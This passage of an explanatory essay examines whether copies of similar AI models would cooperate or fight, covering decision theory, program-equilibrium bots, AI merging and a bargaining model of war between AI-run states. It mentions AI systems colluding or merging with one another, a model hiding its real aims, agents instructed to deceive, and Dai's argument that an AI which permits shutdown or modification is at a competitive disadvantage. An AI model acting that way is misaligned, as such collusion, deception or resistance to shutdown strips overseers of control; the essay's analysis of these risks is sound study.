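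The similarity between AI systems also has limits. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) reports that when customers ask what to buy, models from OpenAI and Anthropic tend to overlook the same lesser-known brands but differ in which brands they recommend. Two such models could share gaps in their knowledge and still make different choices.

### What pulls models together and apart

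One likely cause of the similarity is that developers train on much of the same public text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four families of models on 300 writing systems and found that they erred in nearly the same directions. It attributes this to the web text that all four learned from. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can also make models similar, even when no weights are copied. DeepSeek used it to pass its reasoning model's abilities to a chat model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data, or machine-written text in training sets, could explain the similarity between rival companies' models, but the companies keep the details private.

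Fine-tuning can make models more alike or less alike. Parikh measured how surprising each model's answers were given the other models' answers, in bits. Each extra bit means the answers were half as likely. OLMo 3.1 32B, a model whose developer has published every stage of its training, scored 5.88 bits as a base model and 2.44 after its first round of fine-tuning. Part of that drop came from the model learning to answer questions at all. But the base model already ranked the most popular answer above its main rivals in 68% of categories, so fine-tuning largely brought out an existing preference.

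Two DeepSeek models show the opposite effect. They descend from the same base model, yet one scored 1.61 bits and the other 3.23, and their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. The scores differed mostly because the second model varied its answers more. Even so, the pair is evidence against assuming that models fine-tuned from the same base will stay nearly identical.

Whether models will become more alike as they grow is a separate matter. Statistical learning theory gives one reason to think so. It splits a model's average squared error on a new example into three parts:

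expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Variance is how much a model's predictions differ from one training run to another. Experiments have found that as neural networks get larger, variance grows, peaks and then shrinks, whereas in traditional theory it keeps growing. If three runs of a medium-sized network value a house at $270,000, $300,000 and $330,000, three runs of a very large one might all come within $1,000 of $300,000. Neural networks also seem to favour simple solutions even before training starts, which would make the details of training matter less. But these results mostly concern networks of one design trained on the same kind of data. Differences too small to show up in the average error could still determine what a system does in a rare emergency.

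Evidence on whether AI models are becoming more alike is mixed. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models were more similar to each other, and Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional from one release to the next. But several of the newest Claude models were less conventional than earlier ones, and when Parikh compared only models of the same tier, the overall trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

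The comparison with fighter aircraft also suggests convergence, but this depends on how broad the category is, since vehicles in general include both bicycles and submarines. The reader who proposed the comparison replied that competing powers need AI for the same jobs, so each side's AI for persuasion or engineering would resemble the other side's, even if one side's own systems differed greatly from each other.

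Another early reader of Hubinger's argument predicted the opposite, that the learning algorithms would be alike and the trained models different. They expected developers to repeat even a hugely expensive training run once they had seen it succeed, and expected fine-tuning to produce more or less a new model. The forecast was right about the repeated training runs, but it looks less accurate about behaviour, because the separately trained models still agree on oak.

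Most of these studies asked every model the same question, with no prior history. Deployed agents have different instructions, memories and clients, and even small changes in how people run a model affect its answers. Parikh tested 25 models that can either reason before answering or answer at once, and 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning switched on. An agent that has spent a year reading one firm's emails will presumably differ from its copy at another firm by much more than a model differs with reasoning on or off. The measured similarity is therefore better evidence about newly released models than about agents in use.

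### Similar answers and different goals

Two very similar agents can still serve opposing clients, as in the house sale. Shared errors and habits are evidence about what models have learned, but very weak evidence about what an agent is trying to achieve.

Some studies measure preferences directly. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger language models choose more consistently between possible states of the world. For example, they are less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A, which happened less than 1% of the time in the largest models. This consistency doesn't show that different models share the same preferences. Parikh cites more relevant evidence, a dashboard from the non-profit Center for AI Safety on which different models rank options almost identically when they have to choose between them.

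If that result is right, models from rival companies have similar default values, which is some support for Hubinger's view. But the evidence comes from a questionnaire, where models have no client to give them indexical preferences. Matching answers also don't show that two models are equally well aligned, since a model hiding its real aims could give the same answers as one that isn't.

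## How copies could cooperate by predicting or inspecting each other

If two copies of a model serve rival clients and play a prisoner's dilemma only once, neither can punish the other later for defecting, and standard game theory predicts that both will defect. Similarity could lead them to cooperate instead, either because each expects the other to make the same choice it does, or because they can inspect each other and cooperate only with an agent that will cooperate back.

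### Expecting the other player to think alike

The best-known argument for cooperating with a similar player comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who tried it out on twenty friends and described the results in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Each friend chose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. The payoffs for each pairing were $5, $3, $1 and $0, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. Each friend would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

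Hofstadter thought they should all cooperate. The friends faced the same problem, and if reasoning alone settles the answer, good reasoners will all reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So either everyone cooperates and gets $57, or everyone defects and gets $19. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so. Each player's answer is good evidence of what the others will answer, though it doesn't influence them. Hofstadter concluded that a player should cooperate even if the others' answers are already on the desk in sealed envelopes.

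Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. Some cooperated for reasons unrelated to the argument. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Scott Buresh, who defected, had noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time and guessed, almost correctly, that about a third of the group would cooperate. But he then treated the others' choices as fixed and worked out that defecting would pay him about three times as much. Being able to predict each other through similarity was therefore not enough for cooperation. The players also had to treat their own choices as evidence of what the others would choose, and trust the others to do the same.

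### How much similarity is enough

Copies of an AI model could have much stronger reasons than Hofstadter's friends to expect their choices to match. Evidential decision theory can be used to calculate how strong those reasons must be to justify cooperating. It evaluates an action by how well things go, on average, when the agent takes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out the calculation using the standard payoff letters: *T* (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, *R* (reward) for mutual cooperation, *P* (punishment) for mutual defection and *S* (sucker) for cooperating against a defector.

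Let *p* be the chance that the other agent makes the same choice as this one, whichever choice this one makes. Then:

expected payoff of cooperating = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S*

expected payoff of defecting = *pP* + (1 − *p*)*T*

Cooperating is better when *p*(*R* − *P*) > (1 − *p*)(*T* − *S*). The left side is the benefit of cooperating when the choices match, and the right side is its cost when they don't, each multiplied by its probability. Solving for *p* gives:

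*p* > (*T* − *S*) / ((*R* − *P*) + (*T* − *S*))

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns more on average than defecting when the chance of a match is above 5 / (2 + 5) = 5/7, or about 71%. At 90%, cooperating earns 2.7 on average and defecting earns 1.4. At 60%, cooperating earns 1.8 and defecting earns 2.6.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were only 1.5, the agents would need a 91% chance of matching. The same formula gives a threshold of 4/7 for the game of chicken, so two drivers who are sufficiently alike will both swerve.

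The formula applies only if the other agent would probably defect when this one does, so the rate at which two models agree is not a sound estimate of *p*. Suppose two agents each cooperate in 90% of dilemmas, at random and independently. Their choices match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), well above 5/7. But each agent is 90% likely to cooperate whatever the other does, so cooperating earns 2.7 on average and defecting earns 4.6. Agreement on exam questions, or on the name of a tree, is therefore poor evidence that two models could cooperate in this way.

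### Why a causal reasoner still defects

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. One agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, so a causal reasoner assigns the copy the same chance *q* of cooperating whichever option it considers. Cooperating then earns 3*q* on average, and defecting earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, whatever *q* is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is evidence that the copy will cooperate but doesn't cause the copy to do so.

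Philosophers have the same disagreement about Newcomb's problem. A player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. An evidential reasoner takes one box and a causal reasoner takes both. In a dilemma between copies, each copy is in effect the other's predictor. With Newcomb's amounts, the threshold for *p* is only 50.05%, so an evidential reasoner takes one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), decades of debate have produced no consensus on which theory is right.

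AI systems could follow either theory, or neither consistently. Two perfect copies that reason causally will both defect every time and get 1 each. Human twins do cooperate more often than strangers in prisoner's dilemmas, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nothing suggests they do so because of this argument.

A developer could avoid the dispute by training one model to play both sides. The developer's training decisions would cause both moves, so even a causal reasoner in the developer's position should train the copies to cooperate with each other. Two rival principals who each choose their own agent don't control both moves. A principal whose agent cooperates with similar agents might be tempted to secretly replace it with one that defects.

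### Programs that read each other's code

Rival principals could do better if each agent could see how the other will decide. In a program game, each principal submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither principal could gain by submitting a different one.

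The simplest cooperative program, which dates from the 1980s, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If both principals submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. A principal who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1. Even a causal reasoner now has a reason to submit a cooperative program, because the choice of program affects what the other program does.

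But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to CliqueBot's code, which doesn't change how it runs, is enough to make the original defect against the new version. AI agents that required identical weights to cooperate would have the same problem. If two companies fine-tuned the same model on slightly different data, their agents would defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of programs like CliqueBot to a war between incompatible cliques. Somebody could give each program a list of acceptable partners, but they would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

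A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. If both do this, A simulates B, which simulates A, and the simulation never ends. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld later solved this by making the programs' choices partly random. Suppose each program cooperates outright 5% of the time and otherwise simulates the other and copies its move. The chain then ends after 20 steps on average, and both programs cooperate. However, 5% of the time, each program also cooperates with an opponent that always defects.

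### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues found a way for programs with different code to cooperate without simulating each other. Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If its system of logic proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

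It is less obvious what two FairBots will do. Each is waiting for proof about the other, so mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. Let *A* be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates, let *B* be the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates, and let □ mean "there is a proof that". The argument then has four steps:

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof that FairBot 1 does, so □*A* → *B*. Likewise, □*B* → *A*.
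2. A proof that both cooperate would also prove that each does, so □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that if a system can prove "if *X* has a proof, then *X* is true", it can prove *X* itself.
4. Taking *X* to be "*A* and *B*", the system can prove that both programs cooperate. Both find a proof, and both cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same reasoning to show that two FairBots form a program equilibrium. A principal who replaced their FairBot with a program that defects against the other FairBot would get 1 instead of 3, because the other FairBot would find no proof of cooperation, so it would defect too.

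FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely exploit it. To avoid missing that gain, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a pure defector. The programs behave as follows:

| Program | Against a copy | Against FairBot | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
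|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

FairBots can cooperate even if their designers wrote them in different programming languages or used different systems of logic. So if AI systems could prove things about each other, they would need much less similarity to cooperate than Hubinger expected them to have. Kindness alone would not be enough, because a PrudentBot defects against an agent that cooperates unconditionally, getting 5 while that agent gets 0.

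Today's AI systems are far from being able to produce such proofs. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, calls it hopeless in practice to verify a general program whose author may be trying to deceive the reader. In a 2013 open tournament in which programs received each other's source code, the top three ignored it and played randomly. Neural networks are even harder to read. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* compares AI systems reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. An agent would also need to know that the weights it had inspected were the ones producing the other agent's decision, and that no hidden instruction was changing that decision.

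### Cooperation from a noisy measure of difference

Agents may not need to understand each other fully to cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) studied agents that see only a single number measuring how differently they make the decision at hand. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the agents might learn that the same code produced them both.

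In their main example, a prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each principal chooses a threshold for its agent. The agent observes the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the result is no greater than its own threshold.

If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and get 3. Suppose A's principal lowers its threshold to 0.9 in order to defect more often. The true difference is now 0.1, so 20% of the time A sees a number above 0.9 and defects, and 10% of the time B sees a number above 1 and defects. A gains 1 whenever it defects and loses 3 whenever B does, so its average payoff is 3 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 2.9. Lowering the threshold made A less similar to B, and A lost more from B's defections than it gained from its own.

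Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, agents can sustain any outcome that full transparency would allow. They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way in a more complex prisoner's dilemma, where full mutual cooperation scored −1 and full mutual defection −5. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally defected by the end. In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, and 26 of these ended in partial cooperation. The average score across all 28 was about −2.77, slightly closer to full cooperation than to full defection.

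This is the best experimental support here for the idea that similarity itself can sustain cooperation, although it comes from small networks in an artificial game. The networks needed special preparation, and they lost some of their cooperation once they began training against each other. They also received an honest measure of similarity, which rival principals would have reason to falsify. That measure compared how the agents made this particular decision, and knowing only that two agents have the same architecture, or even began with the same weights, could be much less informative. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that knowing two agents came from similar training could be enough, but they haven't tested this.

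### Merging into one agent

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed the more drastic solution of merging AI systems. Dai compared two AI systems to two companies that want to work together. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with missed opportunities when one knows something the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers and staff to serve the owners. Dai thought merging might suit AI systems much better than companies, because two AIs could create a third to pursue their combined goals.

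A simple version gives the new AI a weighted sum of the old systems' goals. If *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> measure how well each goal is met, the new AI maximises

*w* × *u*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *u*<sub>B</sub>

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Once the new AI is in control, neither party has to trust the other to keep a promise.

The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely alongside far more capable machines if both relied on the same laws to keep the peace. Dai later replied in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that machines able to merge would not need such laws among themselves. He also argued that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, so these safety measures could put it at a disadvantage against its competitors.

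Merging would solve the enforcement problem, but the parties would still have to agree on the weight *w*. In the house sale, the seller and the buyer have $40,000 to divide. If *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> are their gains in dollars, a merged agent will set the price at $340,000 when *w* gives the seller's gains more weight and at $300,000 when it gives the buyer's more. With equal weights, every price from $300,000 to $340,000 scores the same. The clients could choose a different formula that rewards an even split, but they would have to negotiate that too.

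AI systems' goals also may not be in a form that can be added together. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* objects that if they have no explicit utility function (a formula that scores every outcome), merging may be no easier for them than for people. A more practical option for copies of the same model is to give both clients' instructions to a third copy and let it decide. Each side would at least know what kind of system it was trusting, but a client who expected to do better by fighting could refuse arbitration.

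### Too many stable outcomes

Transparency makes cooperation possible, but not the only stable outcome. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. Some equilibria are also very unequal. In the original prisoner's dilemma, suppose that principal A submits a program that defects a third of the time, principal B submits one that always cooperates, and each program always defects if the other principal submits anything else. A gets about 3.67 on average and B gets 2. B would prefer an equal deal, but gets at most 1 by changing its program alone. Inspection doesn't settle which principal should give way, so if B submits a program that demands the same advantage for B, the two programs defect against each other and both principals get 1.

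Similarity can narrow the options. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff in a class of symmetric games that includes their prisoner's dilemma, provided the measure of difference meets certain conditions. In their experiment, the two networks' final scores differed by only 0.04 on average. But worse equilibria remain. In the example with thresholds, any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is stable, and so is constant defection.

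Similar agents may also share their doubts. Robert Wolf, a mathematician and friend of Hofstadter's, imagined twenty people who each have a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is best if everyone is sure to do it. But if each of the others has more than about an 11% chance of pressing, the chance that all nineteen hold back drops below 10%, and pressing pays more on average. A player who hesitates slightly infers that the others are hesitating too, which makes pressing look better, and the others reason the same way. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt". Copies that use themselves as models of each other could be especially prone to it.

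### When the players have different roles

Copies can cooperate even when their goals conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, each copy cares only about its own payoff, but two evidential reasoners in symmetric positions both cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. Shah's objection about indexical preferences (preferences that refer to the agent itself) is therefore less decisive for such agents in symmetric situations.

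In the house sale, the seller's agent held out for $335,000 and the buyer's for $305,000, so each demanded $35,000 of the $40,000 between their clients' price limits. If the agents were copies that reasoned evidentially, and both knew those limits, each could infer that if it demanded more than half, the other would too, and the sale would fail. They would therefore settle at $320,000, which splits the $40,000 evenly.

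In most negotiations, however, the seller doesn't know the most the buyer would pay. Their positions also differ in ways that aren't obviously symmetrical, for instance if the seller needs the money this week and the buyer can wait a year. An agent's own decision may then be weak evidence of what its copy will do. Between states, the differences could be much greater, since one might have more weapons and the other more time.

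Some problems require similar agents to act differently. Hofstadter imagined offering twenty people $1 billion that would be paid out only if exactly one of them sent a telegram. If all twenty reason identically to a definite answer, either all send one or none does, and nobody wins. Without talking, their best strategy is for each to send a telegram with probability 1/20, which produces a winner about 38% of the time. If the players were numbered from 1 to 20 and all knew that number 1 should send the telegram, they would succeed every time. Copies of an AI can have this problem with any task that only one of them should do, and a small difference between them can solve it.

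### Language models in games with visible code

Recent experiments have tested whether language models can read and write strategies for such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they also replaced the other names in the code with random strings. This skill is useful for inspecting another agent, but in a program game an agent has to predict a program that may be reacting to the agent's own code.

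In a second experiment, agents built on the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other and could revise them nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's last program and the results. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't do much better than them. The researchers then modelled a population in which types that earned more became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over.

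All these agents ran on the same model, so the different outcomes came from their instructions and the game. Shared weights and visible code did not lead them all to the same equilibrium. The experiment is weaker evidence about inspection, because each program played ten rounds and could punish a defector without reading its code. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first version and much less after that.

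Glass instead used a one-shot decision and strategies written in plain English rather than code. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally with the other or takes it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Nine strategies played each other in both roles. The strategy that scored highest shares with exactly those that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth. Always taking came last, because only the strategy that always shares gave it anything.

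When the winning strategy met itself, its rule was consistent with both sharing and taking. FairBot resolves the same circularity with Löb's theorem, whereas here the language model judged that the players should share. Such a judgement is much easier to obtain than a proof, and it doesn't depend on identical wording. But it can be wrong, and in this game a strategy loses about five times as much when another player wrongly refuses to share with it as it saves by refusing to share.

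The game favoured cooperation in other ways. Its payoffs assume that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, so the dictator loses little by sharing compared with what the other player gains. A single model also interpreted every strategy, and each player had to follow its published strategy. Rival states would each use their own interpreter, and neither could be sure that the other's AI would follow its published strategy.

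## Bargaining failure and war between AI systems

Two AI systems that command the weapons of rival states could both prefer a settlement to a war and still fight, as human leaders often have. James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how this can happen even when leaders reason well. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree in advance to the outcome the war would have produced and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. An explanation of a war has to show what stopped the two sides from making that deal.

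Fearon's analysis leaves out leaders who start wars irrationally and leaders who gain from a war while their citizens suffer the harm. The first omission is quite reasonable for highly capable AI systems, but the second is less so because an AI system might care little about the people who would die.

### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, states A and B are in dispute over a territory. A settlement gives A a share *x* and B the rest, 1 − *x*. If they fight, A wins the whole territory with probability *p*, and the war costs them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A cost of 0.1 is as bad as losing a tenth of the territory. Then:

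A's expected payoff from war = *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>

B's expected payoff from war = 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>

Both sides prefer a settlement to war if *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range. If A has a 0.6 chance of victory and war costs each side 0.1, A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. The range is as wide as the total cost of the war, so it exists whenever war costs something, provided both sides know the odds, neither likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the territory at any point.

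The costs in this model are relative to the value of the prize. An AI system that cared mainly about who would control the world for the next thousand years might treat a hundred million deaths as a cost of 0.01, which would leave a very narrow range. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that training could produce spiteful systems. If developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by harming the others, even if it also loses something itself. If A and B each counted any loss to the other as a gain for itself half that size, the range in the example would shrink from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63.

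More destructive weapons widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. If war did 0.7 of damage to each side, A would expect −0.1 from fighting and B would expect −0.3, so each would rather give up the whole territory than fight. A war that could end humanity should therefore be the easiest to avoid, as long as both sides count the end of humanity as a loss.

### Disagreement about odds and resolve

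The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance at 0.8, B puts A's chance at 0.5, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A will accept nothing below 0.7 and B will concede at most 0.6, so no deal satisfies both. The gap between their estimates, 0.3, is greater than their combined loss from war, 0.2.

Fearon considers three reasons why two states might disagree about how a war between them would go. National pride or another emotion may bias their estimates. Their analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated. Or each side may know things the other doesn't, such as its own battle plans. Perfect reasoners with the same information would reach the same estimate, so only private information can make them disagree.

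Sharing the information would restore the bargaining range, but it can also sacrifice an advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about these advantages, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared.

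War can also break out when both sides agree on the odds but one doesn't know how bad fighting would be for the other. Suppose both know that A has a 0.6 chance of winning and would suffer losses of 0.1 in a war. A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's losses would be 0.3 and a 40% chance that they would be only 0.1. If A demands 0.7, B will accept in either case. If A demands 0.9, B will accept only if its losses would be 0.3, and A can expect 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. This is more than 0.7, so A demands 0.9 and accepts a 40% chance of war.

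B could announce that it would lose little in a war, but it would have reason to say this even if it were false, so A would learn nothing. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected bluster and took little notice. To convince a rival, a state has to do something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and that can bring on the war.

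AI could make these problems harder. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to a war between AI and people, and argues that information failures are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, and AI systems are hard to interpret and analyse information differently from people. Two states would have the same trouble measuring each other's AI capabilities, although similar AI systems would analyse information in similar ways.

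Disagreement about the odds can't by itself lead to a war that is ruinous for both sides. If war would do each side damage worth 0.7 of what they are fighting over, their estimates of one side's chance of winning would have to differ by more than 1.4, and probabilities never differ by more than 1. A side could still demand too much because it misjudges how much its rival fears such a war.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

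Two sides that know everything relevant about each other may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The prospect of later retaliation doesn't deter them, because the victim would be dead.

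Two states can be left with no peaceful division of territory that satisfies both when attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose A wins all the territory with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does, and each side's losses from war are worth 0.1 of the territory. A then expects 0.65 of the territory from a surprise attack and B expects 0.45. These shares add up to 1.10, so no division can give both sides as much as they expect from attacking. Fearon thought that advantages this large were rare, and that smaller ones mattered mainly because they narrow the range of bargains both sides would accept and make other problems harder to solve. Large advantages might become more common if AI systems could disable a rival's weapons or computers in a single attack.

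A rising power has a similar difficulty. Suppose the territory is worth 1 a year and each side values every year at 90% of the year before, so permanent control is worth 10. War costs each side 1. A's chance of winning is 30% this year and will be 70% from next year on. If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, A will be strong enough to demand 80% of the territory in every later year. Even if A lets B have the whole territory this year, B's total will be 2.8.

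So B attacks, although both sides would do better if A let B keep 65% of the territory permanently. That deal would be worth 6.5 to B and 3.5 to A, while war is worth 6 to B and 2 to A. But A can't bind itself to keep the deal once it is stronger. Fearon points out that B goes to war to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of commitment problem. AI progress could cause such a shift if a new model gave one state much better weapons within months. A state that expected its rival's next system to be decisive would be in B's position.

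Some disputes are over things that the two sides can't divide, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon found indivisibility a less convincing explanation for war, because states can usually compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. But the loser of a lottery has no reason to accept the result unless something binds it to, so indivisibility is mostly another commitment problem.

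### What AI systems could show each other

AI systems that can inspect each other or merge might be able to make binding promises that human diplomats can't. The Center on Long-Term Risk also describes how they might compare military secrets safely. Each side would provide a copy of its AI system, and the copies would inspect each other and report only the information a deal required. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, such copies could have studied both countries' war plans and reported only Japan's chance of winning. Japan and Russia could then have based a settlement on that figure.

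In theory, agents that can share secrets in return for binding promises always have an efficient equilibrium available. The center gives three reasons why real systems might not reach it. A developer that stopped to make its system more transparent could fall behind its rivals. Early systems might be able to start a war before they could design trustworthy successors. And a very complex system's willingness to fight might be impossible to summarise, so a rival could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations. The first two problems would be most serious early in a takeoff, when power might also be shifting fastest.

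### Racing to commit

Like drivers in a game of chicken, bargainers have an incentive to bind themselves to a tough demand before their rivals do. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem. An agent that rushes may commit before it knows what its rival has done, and the two may end up with demands that can't both be met.

In the first example, where the range is 0.5 to 0.7, suppose each side can either wait or commit. If both wait, they settle at 0.6. If only one commits, it gets 0.08 more than it would have by waiting. If both commit, they fight.

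| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| A commits | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.50, 0.30 |

A does better by committing if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that B will wait, and the same is true for B. If they choose independently and follow the same plan, then in the only equilibrium each commits 80% of the time, so they fight in 64% of disputes.

Now suppose war would cost each side 0.7 and the demands are the same as before. Each side would then commit only about 11% of the time, and they would fight in about 1.3% of disputes. But over 50 such disputes, the chance of at least one war would be about 48%. Two rational systems could therefore fight a war that destroys a world both wanted to keep, even if each knew the other's strength and costs exactly.

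Incompatible ideas of fairness can have the same effect without any race. A's system might think that the larger population should get the larger share, while B's thinks that the division should depend on history. If neither will accept a deal it considers unfair, they will fight just as if they had made incompatible commitments.

One remedy is for the agents to agree in advance on a second procedure to use if their demands clash, and a third in case the second fails. Another, proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to accept unfair offers just rarely enough that making them brings no benefit. In the house sale, the buyer's agent might consider $320,000 fair while the seller's agent demands $330,000, which would raise the seller's gain from $20,000 to $30,000. If the buyer's agent accepts with a probability slightly below two-thirds, the seller's gain averages just under $20,000,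 so overcharging earns nothing extra and the sale still usually goes through.

### Threats against something harmless

Surrogate goals are meant to limit the damage when an agent carries out a threat. Suppose A's system threatens to destroy B's power grid unless B gives up territory. B could design its own system to treat some harmless act as seriously as an attack on the grid. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of simulating clouds. A's system could then win the same concession by threatening to simulate clouds. If negotiations failed and A's system carried out the threat, it would only run the simulation, and B would still have electricity.

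For this to work, B's system has to give in to threats about clouds as often as it would have given in to threats about the grid. Giving in less often would lead A's system to threaten the grid again, and giving in more often would attract more threats. B's government would also be tempted to overrule its system when only clouds were at stake, and a rival who expected this would choose the grid. Surrogate goals offer little protection in a war of conquest, where a state wins by destroying the other side's forces.

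### What similarity changes in the model

The four channels that Jesse Clifton suggested to Hubinger, through which similarity might affect bargaining, have definite effects in this model.

If similar systems can verify each other's claims more easily, they can compare their evidence about the odds and close the gap between 0.8 and 0.5. But B's system could also verify that A's had bound itself to demand 0.68. If it found out in time, it would accept 0.32, since war would give it only 0.30. That would avoid a war but reward A for the threat. If both systems committed before either could inspect the other, verification would come too late to prevent a war. So the benefit depends partly on whether the systems can inspect each other before they commit.

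Clifton's second channel was shared priors and shared ideas of fairness. Two copies with the same facts shouldn't reach different estimates just because war is complicated, which removes one of Fearon's sources of disagreement. They can still disagree if each has private information. They might also share a bias in favour of their own side. If A's true chance of winning is 0.65 and each copy overrates its own side by 0.15, A's copy will put A's chance at 0.8 and B's copy will put it at 0.5. Two identical systems can therefore reach the same estimates that left no possible deal in the earlier example.

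A shared idea of fairness is more clearly helpful. Any figure between 0.5 and 0.7 would do, and two systems that both see 0.6 as the natural compromise can settle there. But separate tuning, which worried Clifton, could undo this agreement about what is fair. If A's government trains its copy to hold out for 0.65, and B's trains its copy to concede no more than 0.55, the copies will fight despite their common origin. Clifton had little intuition for how these differences would compare with those between systems that had never been alike.

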